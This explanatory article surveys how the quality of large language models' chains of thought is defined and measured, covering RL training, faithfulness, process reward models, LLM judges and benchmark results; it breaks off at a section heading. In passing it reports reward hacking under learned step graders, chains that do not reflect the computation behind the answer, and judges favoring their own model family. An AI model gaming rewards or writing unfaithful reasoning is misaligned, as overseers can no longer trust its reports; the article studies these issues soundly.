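# The quality of chain-of-thought reasoning in large language models, and the internal activity behind it

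## What is a chain of thought, and what makes one good?

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a large language model writes before its final answer. The model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. When a user asks it to simplify a fraction, it may give the result at once or first write a few lines of working. On mathematical and logical problems, this working tends to make the result more reliable. People can also inspect it when they debug a system or teach from its output.

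The quality of the reasoning is separate from whether the answer is right, though the two usually go together. Researchers study chains of thought by reading them and by recording the numbers that the network computes while it writes. It is still an open question whether any of this internal activity tracks the quality of the reasoning, or only the likelihood that the answer will be right.

The fraction 16/64 shows how an invalid step can give a correct answer. Striking out the 6 in both numbers leaves 1/4, which is the right value, but only common factors can be cancelled, and these 6s are digits. In a foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story from the writer Haim Shapira, who "simplified" 16/64 this way in front of a class of engineering students and heard no objection for more than a minute and a half.

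Algebra shows that the step works only by luck. If the numerator has digits *a* and *c* and the denominator has digits *c* and *b*, striking out *c* keeps the value only when (10*a* + *c*)/(10*c* + *b*) = *a*/*b*, which rearranges to 9*ab* = *c*(10*a* − *b*). For 16/64, both sides equal 36. For 16/65, they are 45 and 30, and the same trick gives 1/5, which is wrong. The trick works for only three other proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators: 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

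### How a model writes the steps

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes in the question and everything written so far, and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the network again. Training shapes those probabilities by minimizing −Σ log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₍<ₜ₎), the sum over a text of how improbable the network made each token, *x*ₜ, given the tokens before it. A chain of thought is produced by the same loop as any other text, with no separate module for reasoning. It matters because every token written after a step can depend on that step.

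Researchers had already trained models to write intermediate steps, in what some called scratchpads. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) then found, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, that prompting was enough. When they put eight worked examples before a question, large models wrote out steps of their own. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, from 16% to 47%. The method helped only models with roughly 100 billion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than they did without them.

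One pass through the network has a fixed number of stages, so it cannot keep working until a hard problem is done. Writing helps because the model can continue over more passes, using the text as memory. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) builds on theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal, which shows that in an idealized setting, a transformer (the standard design for language models) that may write *t* tokens can carry out any computation of *t* steps on a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer.

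Wei and colleagues also tested whether the gain came simply from writing extra tokens or from better recall of relevant knowledge. In one variant, the model replaced the steps with a row of dots as long as the equation it needed. In another, it wrote the steps after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as no chain, so neither explanation accounted for the gain. However, the content of the steps may matter less than these results suggest. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites studies in which models reached right answers from prompts with invalid worked examples, as long as the examples kept a coherent structure.

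### How long chains came to check and backtrack

In 2022, chains of thought were a few sentences long. Today's reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens. They try an approach, drop it, and check results before relying on them. Much of this change came from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They started from a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and skipped the usual stage of training on human-approved solutions. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and a program checked the final answers. Each response earned 1 if its answer was correct and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI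 models*. A second reward checked that the working and the answer were in their assigned places, but neither reward assessed the reasoning itself.

The training method then compares each response's reward with those of the others in its group. The response's advantage is *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation), where *r*ᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Suppose all 16 responses to "simplify 16/64" have the right format and four of them end in 1/4. The mean reward for accuracy is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A response that reached 1/4 by striking out the sixes would also get +1.73, because the advantage depends only on the rewards, which are the same for all four correct responses.

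Over training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) treats "wait" and "alternatively" as typical signs that a model is reconsidering what it has written. Guo and colleagues chose not to use a learned model to grade the steps because they had seen such graders lead to reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without doing the task.

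How much of this behavior reinforcement learning creates is in dispute. *SRPO* (2025) describes a similar training run in which reflection, correction and backtracking became more frequent as training went on. But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested the base model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 500 mathematics problems and found that it already wrote "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible if reinforcement learning mostly amplifies existing habits. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) lean toward this view in their survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*. They suggest that base models already have the abilities and that training teaches them when to use them.

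### What people mean by quality

Soundness is the aspect closest to the everyday idea of good reasoning. A chain is sound if its conclusion doesn't rest on any false or unsupported step, and flawed otherwise. For example, reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by dividing both numbers by 16 is sound, but striking out the sixes is flawed even though it gives the same answer.

The words "on which its conclusion rests" matter for reasoning models because a chain can contain a false step and still be sound. If a chain strikes out the sixes, continues with "wait, that is not a legal step", and then divides both numbers by 16, it is sound because its conclusion rests on the division. Anyone who marks each step separately and fails a chain for one error will wrongly fail this one.

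A good chain is also complete, meaning that it includes every step the conclusion needs. Wei and colleagues found chains that went wrong because a single step was missing. Its steps should be relevant to the problem too. It is true that 64 is the cube of 4, for example, but this doesn't help with the fraction.

A chain of thought is efficient when little of its reasoning is wasted. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, look for waste both in the structure of the whole chain, where a model may reopen a finished line of reasoning or restart needlessly, and within single steps, where it may hedge or repeat itself. DeepSeek-R1's developers say it still reasons too long about simple questions. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) defines a response's inefficiency statistically as the fraction of its total predictive dependence that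 falls on reasoning off the path to the answer.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. Unlike the other qualities, it can't be judged from the text alone. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing it by changing a step that should affect the solution and checking whether the answer changes as it should. A model whose training text often included 16/64 = 1/4 might recall the result and write a correct division before it, which would make the chain sound but unfaithful. If the model instead matched digits and wrote that it had done so, the chain would be faithful even though the step is flawed.

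Researchers don't use these terms consistently, so two papers can report on "faithfulness" but measure different things. Nwadike and colleagues use "validity" to mean something close to soundness. The grading rubric in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) defines "faithfulness" as internal consistency without leaps or hidden shortcuts, which is again mostly soundness. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes what good reasoning should look like from whether the text reflects the process behind it, but it also cites an account of faithfulness that includes procedural soundness and completeness.

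Improving one of these aspects can worsen another. The chain "16/64 = 1/4" is short, but it leaves out the step that would show whether the model divided or struck out digits. Adding "check: 4 × 16 = 64" makes the result more secure but uses more tokens. A faithful record of a search includes its dead ends, so cutting them makes the chain more efficient but may make it less faithful. R1-Zero's chains sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so when Guo and colleagues built its successor, DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the chains easier to read but the model slightly less accurate.

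There is no formula for weighing a chain's brevity against a missing justification. Zhang and colleagues leave this to a language model, which compares two chains on each aspect and then gives an overall preference. They kept only chains whose final answers were right, so that the better and worse chains differed in quality but not in the correctness of their final answers.

### Right and wrong answers, sound and flawed chains

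Soundness and answer correctness can combine in four ways, and one fraction is enough to show them all.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound chain | Divide both numbers by 16: 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4. Answer: 1/4. | The same division, with the same result of 1/4, but a slip in copying. Answer: 1/14. |
| Flawed chain | Strike out the 6 above and the 6 below. Answer: 1/4. | Halve the top four times to get 1 and the bottom three times to get 8. Answer: 1/8. |

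Whether a chain is sound when its result is miscopied into the final answer depends on how we define the chain. If it includes only the steps before the final answer, the slip falls outside it and the chain is still sound. Nwadike and colleagues also require the steps to agree with the final conclusion, so the same chain is invalid under their definition. The table uses the first convention, which has the advantage that one can grade the steps and the final answer independently.

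Models sometimes reach a right answer through flawed reasoning, or a wrong answer through reasoning that is mostly correct. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains with right answers from LaMDA, an early Google model, and found that two had reached the answer by coincidence. Of 50 chains with wrong answers, 46% were correct apart from a minor mistake, such as an arithmetic slip or a missing step. The other 54% misread the problem or were incoherent. A strict yes-or-no definition of soundness gives most of the nearly correct chains the same label as the other 54%, even though the nearly correct ones have less serious errors.

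The chains where soundness and answer correctness differ help researchers tell which of the two an internal signal tracks. If it tracks only correctness, it will be the same for both chains that end in 1/4. If it tracks soundness, it must differ between those two and group the miscopied chain with the proper division.

### The parts of the network

A transformer is a stack of layers. At each token position, it keeps a running activation vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer. In each layer, attention heads and feed-forward neurons compute updates from this vector and add them to it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, has 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer, and a running vector of 4,096 numbers, according to *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification*.

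Attention heads move information between positions. When the model predicts the next token, a head assigns weights to the earlier positions and brings over a weighted mixture of the information there. Pan and colleagues describe "iteration heads", which carry interim results forward. In a counting task, such a head attends to "Step 4" while the model writes "Step 5". If a head fetched the wrong token at the end of a sound derivation, the model could miscopy the answer.

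Feed-forward neurons work within a single position. In the simplest version, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the running vector's entries and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function to get one number, its activation. It then multiplies its own fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the running vector. Ideally, researchers would find a neuron that responds strongly whenever the text contains an illegal algebraic step, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

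So researchers often look for learned features instead. A feature is a pattern across many of the numbers in the vector, or equivalently a direction in the space of possible vectors. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable property of the text. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. Hu and colleagues report that several groups have found such directions for behaviors like reflection and backtracking.

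### Probes, steering and patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. For example, they might record the running vector at the end of each step in thousands of chains, label the steps as sound or flawed, and fit a weighted sum that predicts the label. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in a readable form, but the model may not use it. If most of the sound chains also ended in right answers, the probe may have learned to predict whether the answer is right rather than whether the step is sound.

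Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. Researchers add a multiple of some direction to the running vector and check how the text changes, for instance whether the model writes "wait" and rechecks its work more often. If the text changes, the direction can influence behavior. Steering too strongly can undo the effect, as in a case Hu and colleagues cite where the model returned to its original behavior.

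Patching copies activations from one run into another. For example, a researcher might run the model on one chain that divides by 16 and another that strikes out the sixes, then replace the vector at one layer and position in the second run with the matching vector from the first. If the next step changes from striking out digits to dividing, that step depended on something in the replaced vector.

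## How is the quality of a chain of thought measured?

Training a probe to detect flawed steps requires a large set of labeled steps. The labels can come from human readers, the model's success rate when it continues the chain, a trained scoring model, a language model acting as a judge, or simple statistics of the text. These methods measure different aspects of quality, and some depend more on the final answer than on the reasoning.

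Most measures score single steps, so researchers first have to divide the chain into steps, usually at every blank line. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) split only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence, because a blank line can also fall in the middle of a derivation or a piece of code. By that rule, 1,920 chains from one reasoning model contained 295,453 steps, or about 154 per chain. A different rule would change any per-step figure, such as an error rate.

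### Human labels

The most direct method is to have people read the chain. *ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. For each solution, annotators marked the earliest step that contained an error or recorded that there was none. Marking only the first error meant they didn't have to decide whether a step can be correct when it builds on a false one. But it works poorly for chains that correct themselves, which can be sound despite an early false step.

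In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians labeled every step of the solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent competition problems. Labeling the 200 solutions, which had 1,860 steps in total, took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. The labels cover completeness as well as soundness, because the annotators failed any step that invoked a theorem without showing that it applied. They also failed any step that built on an earlier mistake.

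### Rollout values

Rollouts are cheaper than human grading because they need only a known right answer. Researchers sample *K* continuations from a prefix of the chain of thought, and the rollout value is the fraction that reach the right answer.

Suppose a model has written three steps, and 6 of 8 continuations from that point reach the right answer. After the model writes a fourth step, only 2 of 8 do, and the value falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The two prefixes differ only in the fourth step, so if the fall isn't due to chance, that step made the model less likely to reach the right answer.

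With 8 rollouts, the fall could also be due to chance. The standard error of a value *V* estimated from *K* rollouts is √(*V*(1 − *V*)/*K*), which is about 0.153 for both 0.75 and 0.25. The difference between them has a standard error of √(0.153² + 0.153²) ≈ 0.216, so the fall of 0.50 is about 2.3 standard errors. That is fair evidence if the step was chosen in advance, but weaker evidence if it was found by searching the whole chain for falls. If the true value stayed at 0.5 throughout, a fall this large would still appear at about 4% of steps, or roughly six times in a chain of 150. Using 32 rollouts would halve the standard errors, but a chain of that length would need 4,800 continuations.

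*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a binary search that saves computation. The search tests the prefix that ends halfway through the chain to find which half contains the first error, then repeats the test on that half. A chain of 64 steps then needs about 48 continuations instead of 512. The method counts a prefix as correct if even one continuation succeeds, so it accepts the prefix with 2 successes out of 8 and leaves the harmful fourth step unmarked.

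Even with unlimited rollouts, the value can stay high after a false step. If the model tends to notice and correct the mistake, most continuations will still succeed. Some false steps don't need correcting, such as striking out the sixes in 16/64, which is invalid but gives the right answer, 1/4. A correct step can also have a low value if it leads to work that the model usually gets wrong.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, generated rollout labels with seven models, counting a step as correct if any continuation succeeded, and compared them with human labels. The two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, and larger models did no better than small ones. The researchers then had a language model discard successful continuations that explicitly corrected the step. This raised agreement to between 67% and 69%, so such corrections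 explain part of the mismatch, but most of it has other causes.

A rollout value is therefore best read as a forecast of whether the final answer will be correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that estimate the chance of future success from models that judge whether the current step is correct. An internal unit that follows the rollout value might track the chance of success without tracking whether the current step is correct.

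### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step without running any continuations. It takes the problem and the reasoning up to the end of step *t*, and outputs a number *r*ₜ between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues built one by replacing a language model's final layer, which normally gives the probabilities of the next token, with a small network that outputs a single number. For yes-or-no labels, training minimizes −Σ [*y*ₜ log *r*ₜ + (1 − *y*ₜ) log(1 − *r*ₜ)], where *y*ₜ is 1 if step *t* is labeled correct and 0 if not. For a step labeled correct, a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to this sum, while a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3.

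Researchers identify the first false step as the first one that scores below a set threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5. They score a whole chain by combining its step scores, and the result depends on how they combine them. Suppose nine steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.3. The mean is still high, at 0.89, but the minimum is 0.3 and the product is 0.19. The product also penalizes length, since ten steps at 0.95 give only 0.60.

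The meaning of the scores depends on the labels used in training. According to *StepWiser* (2025), *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) first showed that a model trained on human labels for each step could choose among solutions much better than one trained on final answers alone. Its dataset, PRM800K, took so much human labor that later researchers turned to rollouts for labels.

Zhang and colleagues compared the alternatives on ProcessBench. The benchmark's usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of flawed solutions in which the model correctly identifies the first error and *b* is the share of error-free solutions that it marks as correct. A model that marks every solution as correct has accuracies of 0% and 100%, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

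Training on 860,000 solutions with rollout labels gave an average score of 40.1. Labels from an LLM judge on the same solutions gave 46.5, and human labels gave 56.5 with less than a third as much data. The model trained on rollout labels scored higher than the one trained on human labels on school-level problems (74.0 against 68.2), but lower on the hardest set (19.8 against 44.3).

The order reversed when the researchers had the same models pick the best of eight solutions and counted the correct final answers. The rollout-trained model reached 65.9%, the judge-trained one 65.3% and the human-trained one 64.9%. These gaps are small, and taking the most common answer did better than any of the models, at 66.2%. Still, the rollout-trained model picked right answers at least as often as the others, despite being the worst at finding false steps. Zhang and colleagues also found that existing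 process reward models often gave their lowest score to the final step, where the answer appears, as one would expect if they had learned to grade the answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends reporting both measures because they measure different things.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no special training. Researchers give a language model the problem, the chain and instructions for whatever output they want. Wang and colleagues ask for a list of defects, each with the steps involved, an explanation, a quotation as evidence and a severity from neutral to fatal. Others ask for ratings on a rubric, so in principle a judge can assess completeness, clarity or efficiency as easily as soundness.

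*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric to study how typos and other small changes to a question affect reasoning. GPT-5 rated chains that Claude Opus 4.5 had written for multiple-choice questions. It gave each chain separate scores from 0 to 100 for logical coherence, step completeness, clarity, answer justification and overall quality. The changes lowered the overall score by 2 to 3 points on average.

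The separate ratings were nearly interchangeable. Every pair had a correlation of at least 0.9, so any one rating accounted for at least 81% of the variation in another. The overall score had a correlation of at least 0.94 with each of the others, so Romanou and colleagues used only that score.

GPT-5 may have based all five ratings on one general impression. The qualities may also go together in these chains, since a chain whose reasoning breaks down halfway will usually be incoherent, incomplete and unclear. Each rating could also have influenced the next, because GPT-5 wrote all five in one reply. The correlations are consistent with all three explanations. A better test would be to delete one necessary step from a clear chain. If the completeness rating fell and the clarity rating didn't change, GPT-5 would be distinguishing between the two qualities.

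The prompt also contained the correct answer. Romanou and colleagues removed the final answer from each chain and told GPT-5 to ignore whether the model had been right, but reasoning that leads clearly to option B still reveals that the model chose B. They found that chains with right answers got higher scores on every benchmark, and took this as a sign that the scores were meaningful. A judge that marked chains down for heading toward a wrong answer would produce the same result. So these ratings can't show that reasoning quality differs among chains that reach the correct answer. Showing that would require withholding the correct answer from the judge and comparing only the chains that reached it.

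There is some evidence that judges' comments contain details a model can use to correct its solutions. Wang and colleagues had a panel of models review solutions to a 2026 mathematics competition, then asked the original model to retry the 877 that the panel had flagged. When the model received only the locations of the suspect steps, 71.2% of the retries were correct. Adding the panel's explanations and severity ratings raised this to 76.2%. The explanations may have helped by identifying the flaw, or by revealing part of the correct working.

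Model judges can also favor familiar work. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of the correct steps in GPT-5's. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* calls the test circular when the same family of models supplies the training reward and grades the result.

### Automatic text metrics and a six-part score

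The simplest methods compute a score directly from the text. Some measure visible features, such as the failed-step fraction, which is the share of steps that belong to abandoned approaches. Others, including some of the metrics in the 2023 suite ROSCOE, detect contradictions. A small classifier labels the second of two adjacent sentences as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither, and fewer contradictions give a higher score.

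This measures local consistency, a small part of soundness. "Strike out the sixes" and "this leaves 1/4" don't contradict each other, so the illegal cancellation can pass. Two conflicting claims ten sentences apart can also pass. A chain may lose points for a useful correction, such as "wait, that is not a legal step." *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* cites a study in which the highest correlation between metrics of this kind and human judgments was 0.453.

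The same paper includes a contradiction metric in RQEval, a framework with six scores. Each is an average over questions of the quantity below.

| Score | Quantity for one question | Computed from |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1(*ŷ* = *y*) | Answer |
| Consistency | 2/(*K*(*K* − 1)) × Σ 1(*ŷ*ₖ = *ŷ*ₗ), over pairs of runs | Answers |
| Robustness | (1/*P*) × Σ 1(*ŷ*ₚ = *y*), over rewordings | Answers |
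| Local logical coherence | 1 − (1/(*n* − 1)) × Σ *ψ*(*s*ⱼ, *s*ⱼ₊₁) | Chain |
| Efficiency | 2*c*(1 − *T*)/(*c* + 1 − *T*) | Answer and length |
| Stability | 2/(*K*(*K* − 1)) × Σ BERTScore(*r*ₖ, *r*ₗ), over pairs of runs | Chains |

*ŷ* is the model's answer, *y* is the correct answer, and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. There are *K* = 3 runs and *P* = 3 rewordings of each question. The chain has *n* sentences, and *ψ* is 1 when the classifier finds a contradiction between neighboring sentences. In the efficiency score, *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *T* is the response's length, rescaled from 0 for the model's shortest response to 1 for its longest. BERTScore measures how similar in meaning the full responses *r* from two runs are.

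Two of these scores depend on correctness by definition. Efficiency is 0 for any wrong answer, so a short, sound derivation with a miscopied result scores 0. With the right answer and *T* = 0.25, the same derivation would score 0.86. Robustness counts only questions that the model answered correctly in their original wording. Consistency isn't tied to correctness by definition, but the two correlated at 0.93 across seven models and four sets of questions. With equal weights, the total therefore mostly reflects accuracy, and six of the paper's seven weighting schemes ranked the models identically.

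Coherence was the exception, with a correlation with correctness of −0.08. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* interprets this as a sign that coherence adds information. That may be right, but a noisy metric would also be uncorrelated with correctness. The correlation was calculated from 28 averages, one for each model on each set of questions. These aren't fully independent, and the 95% interval runs from −0.44 to 0.29. Averages also can't show whether a model's more coherent chains are more likely to reach correct answers within a given set of questions.

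According to the paper, a one-sentence reply scores a perfect 1.0 for coherence because it has no neighboring sentences to contradict. An answer of just "1/4" would therefore score higher on coherence than a careful derivation with one clumsy transition. Phi-2, a small model, had the lowest correctness of the seven models but the highest coherence. Stability has a similar weakness, since a model that repeats the same flawed argument three times will score well.

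### How well current graders find false steps

Process reward models have done well on ProcessBench but poorly on harder material. Pandit and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first false step on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. They argue that such models measure whether a step could lead to a correct short answer, not whether the step is correct. That would explain the lower score, since more than three quarters of Hard2Verify's solutions answer open-ended problems, such as proofs. But Hard2Verify's problems are also harder, and stronger models wrote its solutions, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the drop.

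Progress on these models has been uneven. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, improved on its baseline by 9.2%, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from January 2025, was still the strongest overall in the paper's ProcessBench comparison. The paper attributes this to the older model's large supply of step labels.

The best LLM judges are well ahead on Hard2Verify. The scores below are for labeling every step. They combine accuracy on correct steps with accuracy on incorrect steps, as F1 does on ProcessBench. Random guessing would score 50.

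| Grader | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | Pandit and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | Pandit and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| UniversalPRM-7B (process reward model) | 60.3 | Pandit and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 35.5 | Pandit and colleagues |

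The scores don't show that Gemini got worse between versions, because the prompts differed. Pandit and colleagues asked for a simple verdict on each step, while Wang and colleagues asked for a detailed list of defects. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the simple prompt, so the change lowered its score only a little, but it may have lowered other models' scores more. With only 200 solutions, each model's score is also uncertain by 3 to 7 points either way.

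When judges make mistakes, they are usually too lenient. The weaker judges in Pandit and colleagues' tests passed nearly every step. One accepted a proof by cases that omitted a case, an error the human annotators caught. Claude Opus 4.6 did better but still flagged only 62.5% of the steps that annotators had marked as wrong.

Combining several judgments can catch some of the missed errors. Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, debate each other's findings, which raised the score to 82.3 from 69.3 for the best single copy. Most of that gain came from pooling all the copies' findings. A majority vote did much worse than debate because the copies seldom flagged exactly the same step.

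Results outside mathematics are similar. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning with its own scoring formula, GPT-5.4 scored 75.4% and a process reward model trained for medicine scored 56.1%. The medical model caught 83.8% of the wrong steps but also marked many correct steps as wrong. The leading judges had the most trouble with chains that contained redundant steps, which are a problem of efficiency more than of soundness.

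Long chains remain difficult for model judges to assess. The traces in DeltaBench, which covers science, coding and general reasoning, are much longer than the exam-style proofs in Hard2Verify, which have about nine steps. On DeltaBench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.4 and the debating panel scored 61.5, not far above the 50 expected from random guessing. A probe trained on labels from these judges could learn their mistakes along with the real flaws.

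## Which visible features of a chain go with right answers?

Grading every step of a long chain is slow and unreliable, so researchers have also looked for features that are easier to measure, such as a chain's length or how much of it the model spends checking. Early results conflicted. Muennighoff and colleagues raised the accuracy of their model, s1, by appending the word "wait", which made it write and check more. Other groups found that shorter chains did better.

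Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, tested both ideas on ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-oss-120B. Each model wrote 16 chains for each of 300 problems from HARP, a set of American math competition problems with six difficulty levels, and for each of the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond, about 8,000 chains in total per model.

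### Comparing chains for the same question

Hard questions tend to get longer chains and more wrong answers, so length and accuracy can be related even if neither affects the other. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) shows the link between difficulty and length. Five reasoning models tended to write longer chains for puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30.

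Suppose a model's chains for an easy question are either 1,000 or 3,000 characters long, and 90% are right at both lengths. Its chains for a hard question are either 9,000 or 11,000 characters long, and 20% are right at both lengths. Length makes no difference to accuracy on either question, but when the chains are pooled, the short ones are right far more often.

Feng and colleagues avoid this by comparing each chain with the average for its own question. For chain *t* on question *q*, *m*ₜ is the chain's value on some measure, and *y*ₜ is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They subtract the question's averages to get *m*ₜ − *m̄*_q and *y*ₜ − *ȳ*_q, then correlate these differences across all chains. In the example above, the correlation is zero. They leave out questions that a model always or never got right, because *y*ₜ − *ȳ*_q is zero for every chain on those questions. The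 results therefore describe only questions that the model can solve some of the time.

This controls for the difficulty of the question, but not for other differences between attempts. A chain that starts with a poor idea may become long and also end in a wrong answer. The 16 chains also used four settings of temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less probable tokens. Higher temperatures could create a correlation by making chains both messier and less accurate. Claude 3.7 ran at only one temperature and still showed the main result, so temperature can't be the whole explanation.

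### Length, review ratio and failed-step fraction

Feng and colleagues measured length in characters, since different models divide text into different tokens. To measure checking, they split each chain at phrases such as "wait" and "let me verify". Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, then labeled each chunk as progress, if later steps relied on what it produced, or as review, if it only checked, restated or undid earlier work. The review ratio is

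review ratio = (characters in review chunks) / (characters in the whole chain).

A 2,000-character chain with 500 characters in review chunks has a ratio of 0.25. Maverick's labels matched human labels about 90% of the time on a validation set of 30 chains. Most of its errors were review chunks labeled as progress, so the measured ratios are probably somewhat low.

The third measure depends on the structure of the chain. Claude 3.7, with its reasoning mode off, redrew each chain as a graph with one node per step and an arrow wherever a later step used an earlier one. It colored each node to mark a successful step or a failed attempt. The failed-step fraction is

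failed-step fraction = (failed nodes) / (all nodes).

Here is how a short chain about 16/64 might look as a graph.

| Node | Content | Builds on | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Problem: simplify 16/64 | | Successful |
| 2 | Strike out the sixes to get 1/4 | 1 | Failed |
| 3 | Try the same trick on 16/65, which wrongly gives 1/5 | 2 | Failed |
| 4 | Notice that 16 divides both numbers | 1 | Successful |
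| 5 | 16 ÷ 16 = 1 | 4 | Successful |
| 6 | 64 ÷ 16 = 4 | 4 | Successful |
| 7 | Check: 4 × 16 = 64 | 6 | Successful |
| 8 | Final answer: 1/4 | 5, 6 | Successful |

Two of the eight nodes failed, so the fraction is 0.25. Two more correct checks would lower it to 0.20 without improving the argument.

"Failed" means that the model abandoned the attempt. Feng and colleagues stress that the label doesn't indicate whether the step was correct, and that a chain with no failed nodes can still end in a wrong answer. A three-node chain (the problem, the illegal step of striking out the sixes, and the answer 1/4) would score a perfect 0, because the model never abandons the illegal step.

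The measure also penalizes some good reasoning. It counts node 3 as a failure, even though testing the trick on 16/65 was a sensible way to expose its flaw. *ARBOR* (2026), a system for finding faults in long chains, instead tracks whether a line of reasoning can still lead to a solution, and counts leaving a dead end as justified.

### What the correlations showed

For most of the ten models, chains for the same question were more often right if they were shorter or contained less review. Claude 3.7 was an exception on mathematics, where its right answers went with more review. A lower failed-step fraction went with higher accuracy in all ten models, on both mathematics and science.

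The correlations were most consistent on the three hardest levels of HARP. On easier questions the results were mixed, and some DeepSeek models did better with longer chains or more review. Feng and colleagues plausibly suggest that a model can solve an easy question in many ways, so the course of any one attempt matters less.

How early the first failed step appeared had little to do with accuracy, and models weren't consistently more accurate when they gave a clear reason for each check. On mathematics, nearly all the models were right more often when the direct argument was longer, meaning that the shortest path from problem to answer in the graph had more steps. This was true even though longer texts usually weren't more accurate.

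### Choosing among finished chains

Feng and colleagues then used each measure to choose an answer. They sampled 64 chains from each model for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and for each GPQA-Diamond question. Choosing the chain with the lowest failed-step fraction raised accuracy on AIME by about 5 to 13 percentage points over a random choice, and it also raised every model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. Choosing by length or review ratio gave smaller gains for most models, and choosing the shortest chain didn't improve GPT-oss-120B's accuracy on AIME.

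These are useful gains, but 5 to 13 points on 30 problems is about 1.5 to 4 problems. The error bars come from resampling the 64 chains for each problem, so they don't reflect the uncertainty from having so few problems. The comparison also doesn't include picking the most common answer among the 64 chains, a simple rule that beat the process reward models in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

The selection test by Feng and colleagues is better described as a test of prediction, though they present it as causal evidence. All 64 chains are finished before anyone chooses among them, so the choice changes nothing in them. Someone with an answer key could choose a chain with the right answer whenever there was one, but the key wouldn't have caused the model to reason well.

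Such rules can be fragile. When the researchers ran the same test on harder HARP problems and chose the Qwen chain with the smallest length or review ratio, accuracy fell to zero. They suspect that Qwen's developers had trained it on these problems.

### Deleting a failed branch

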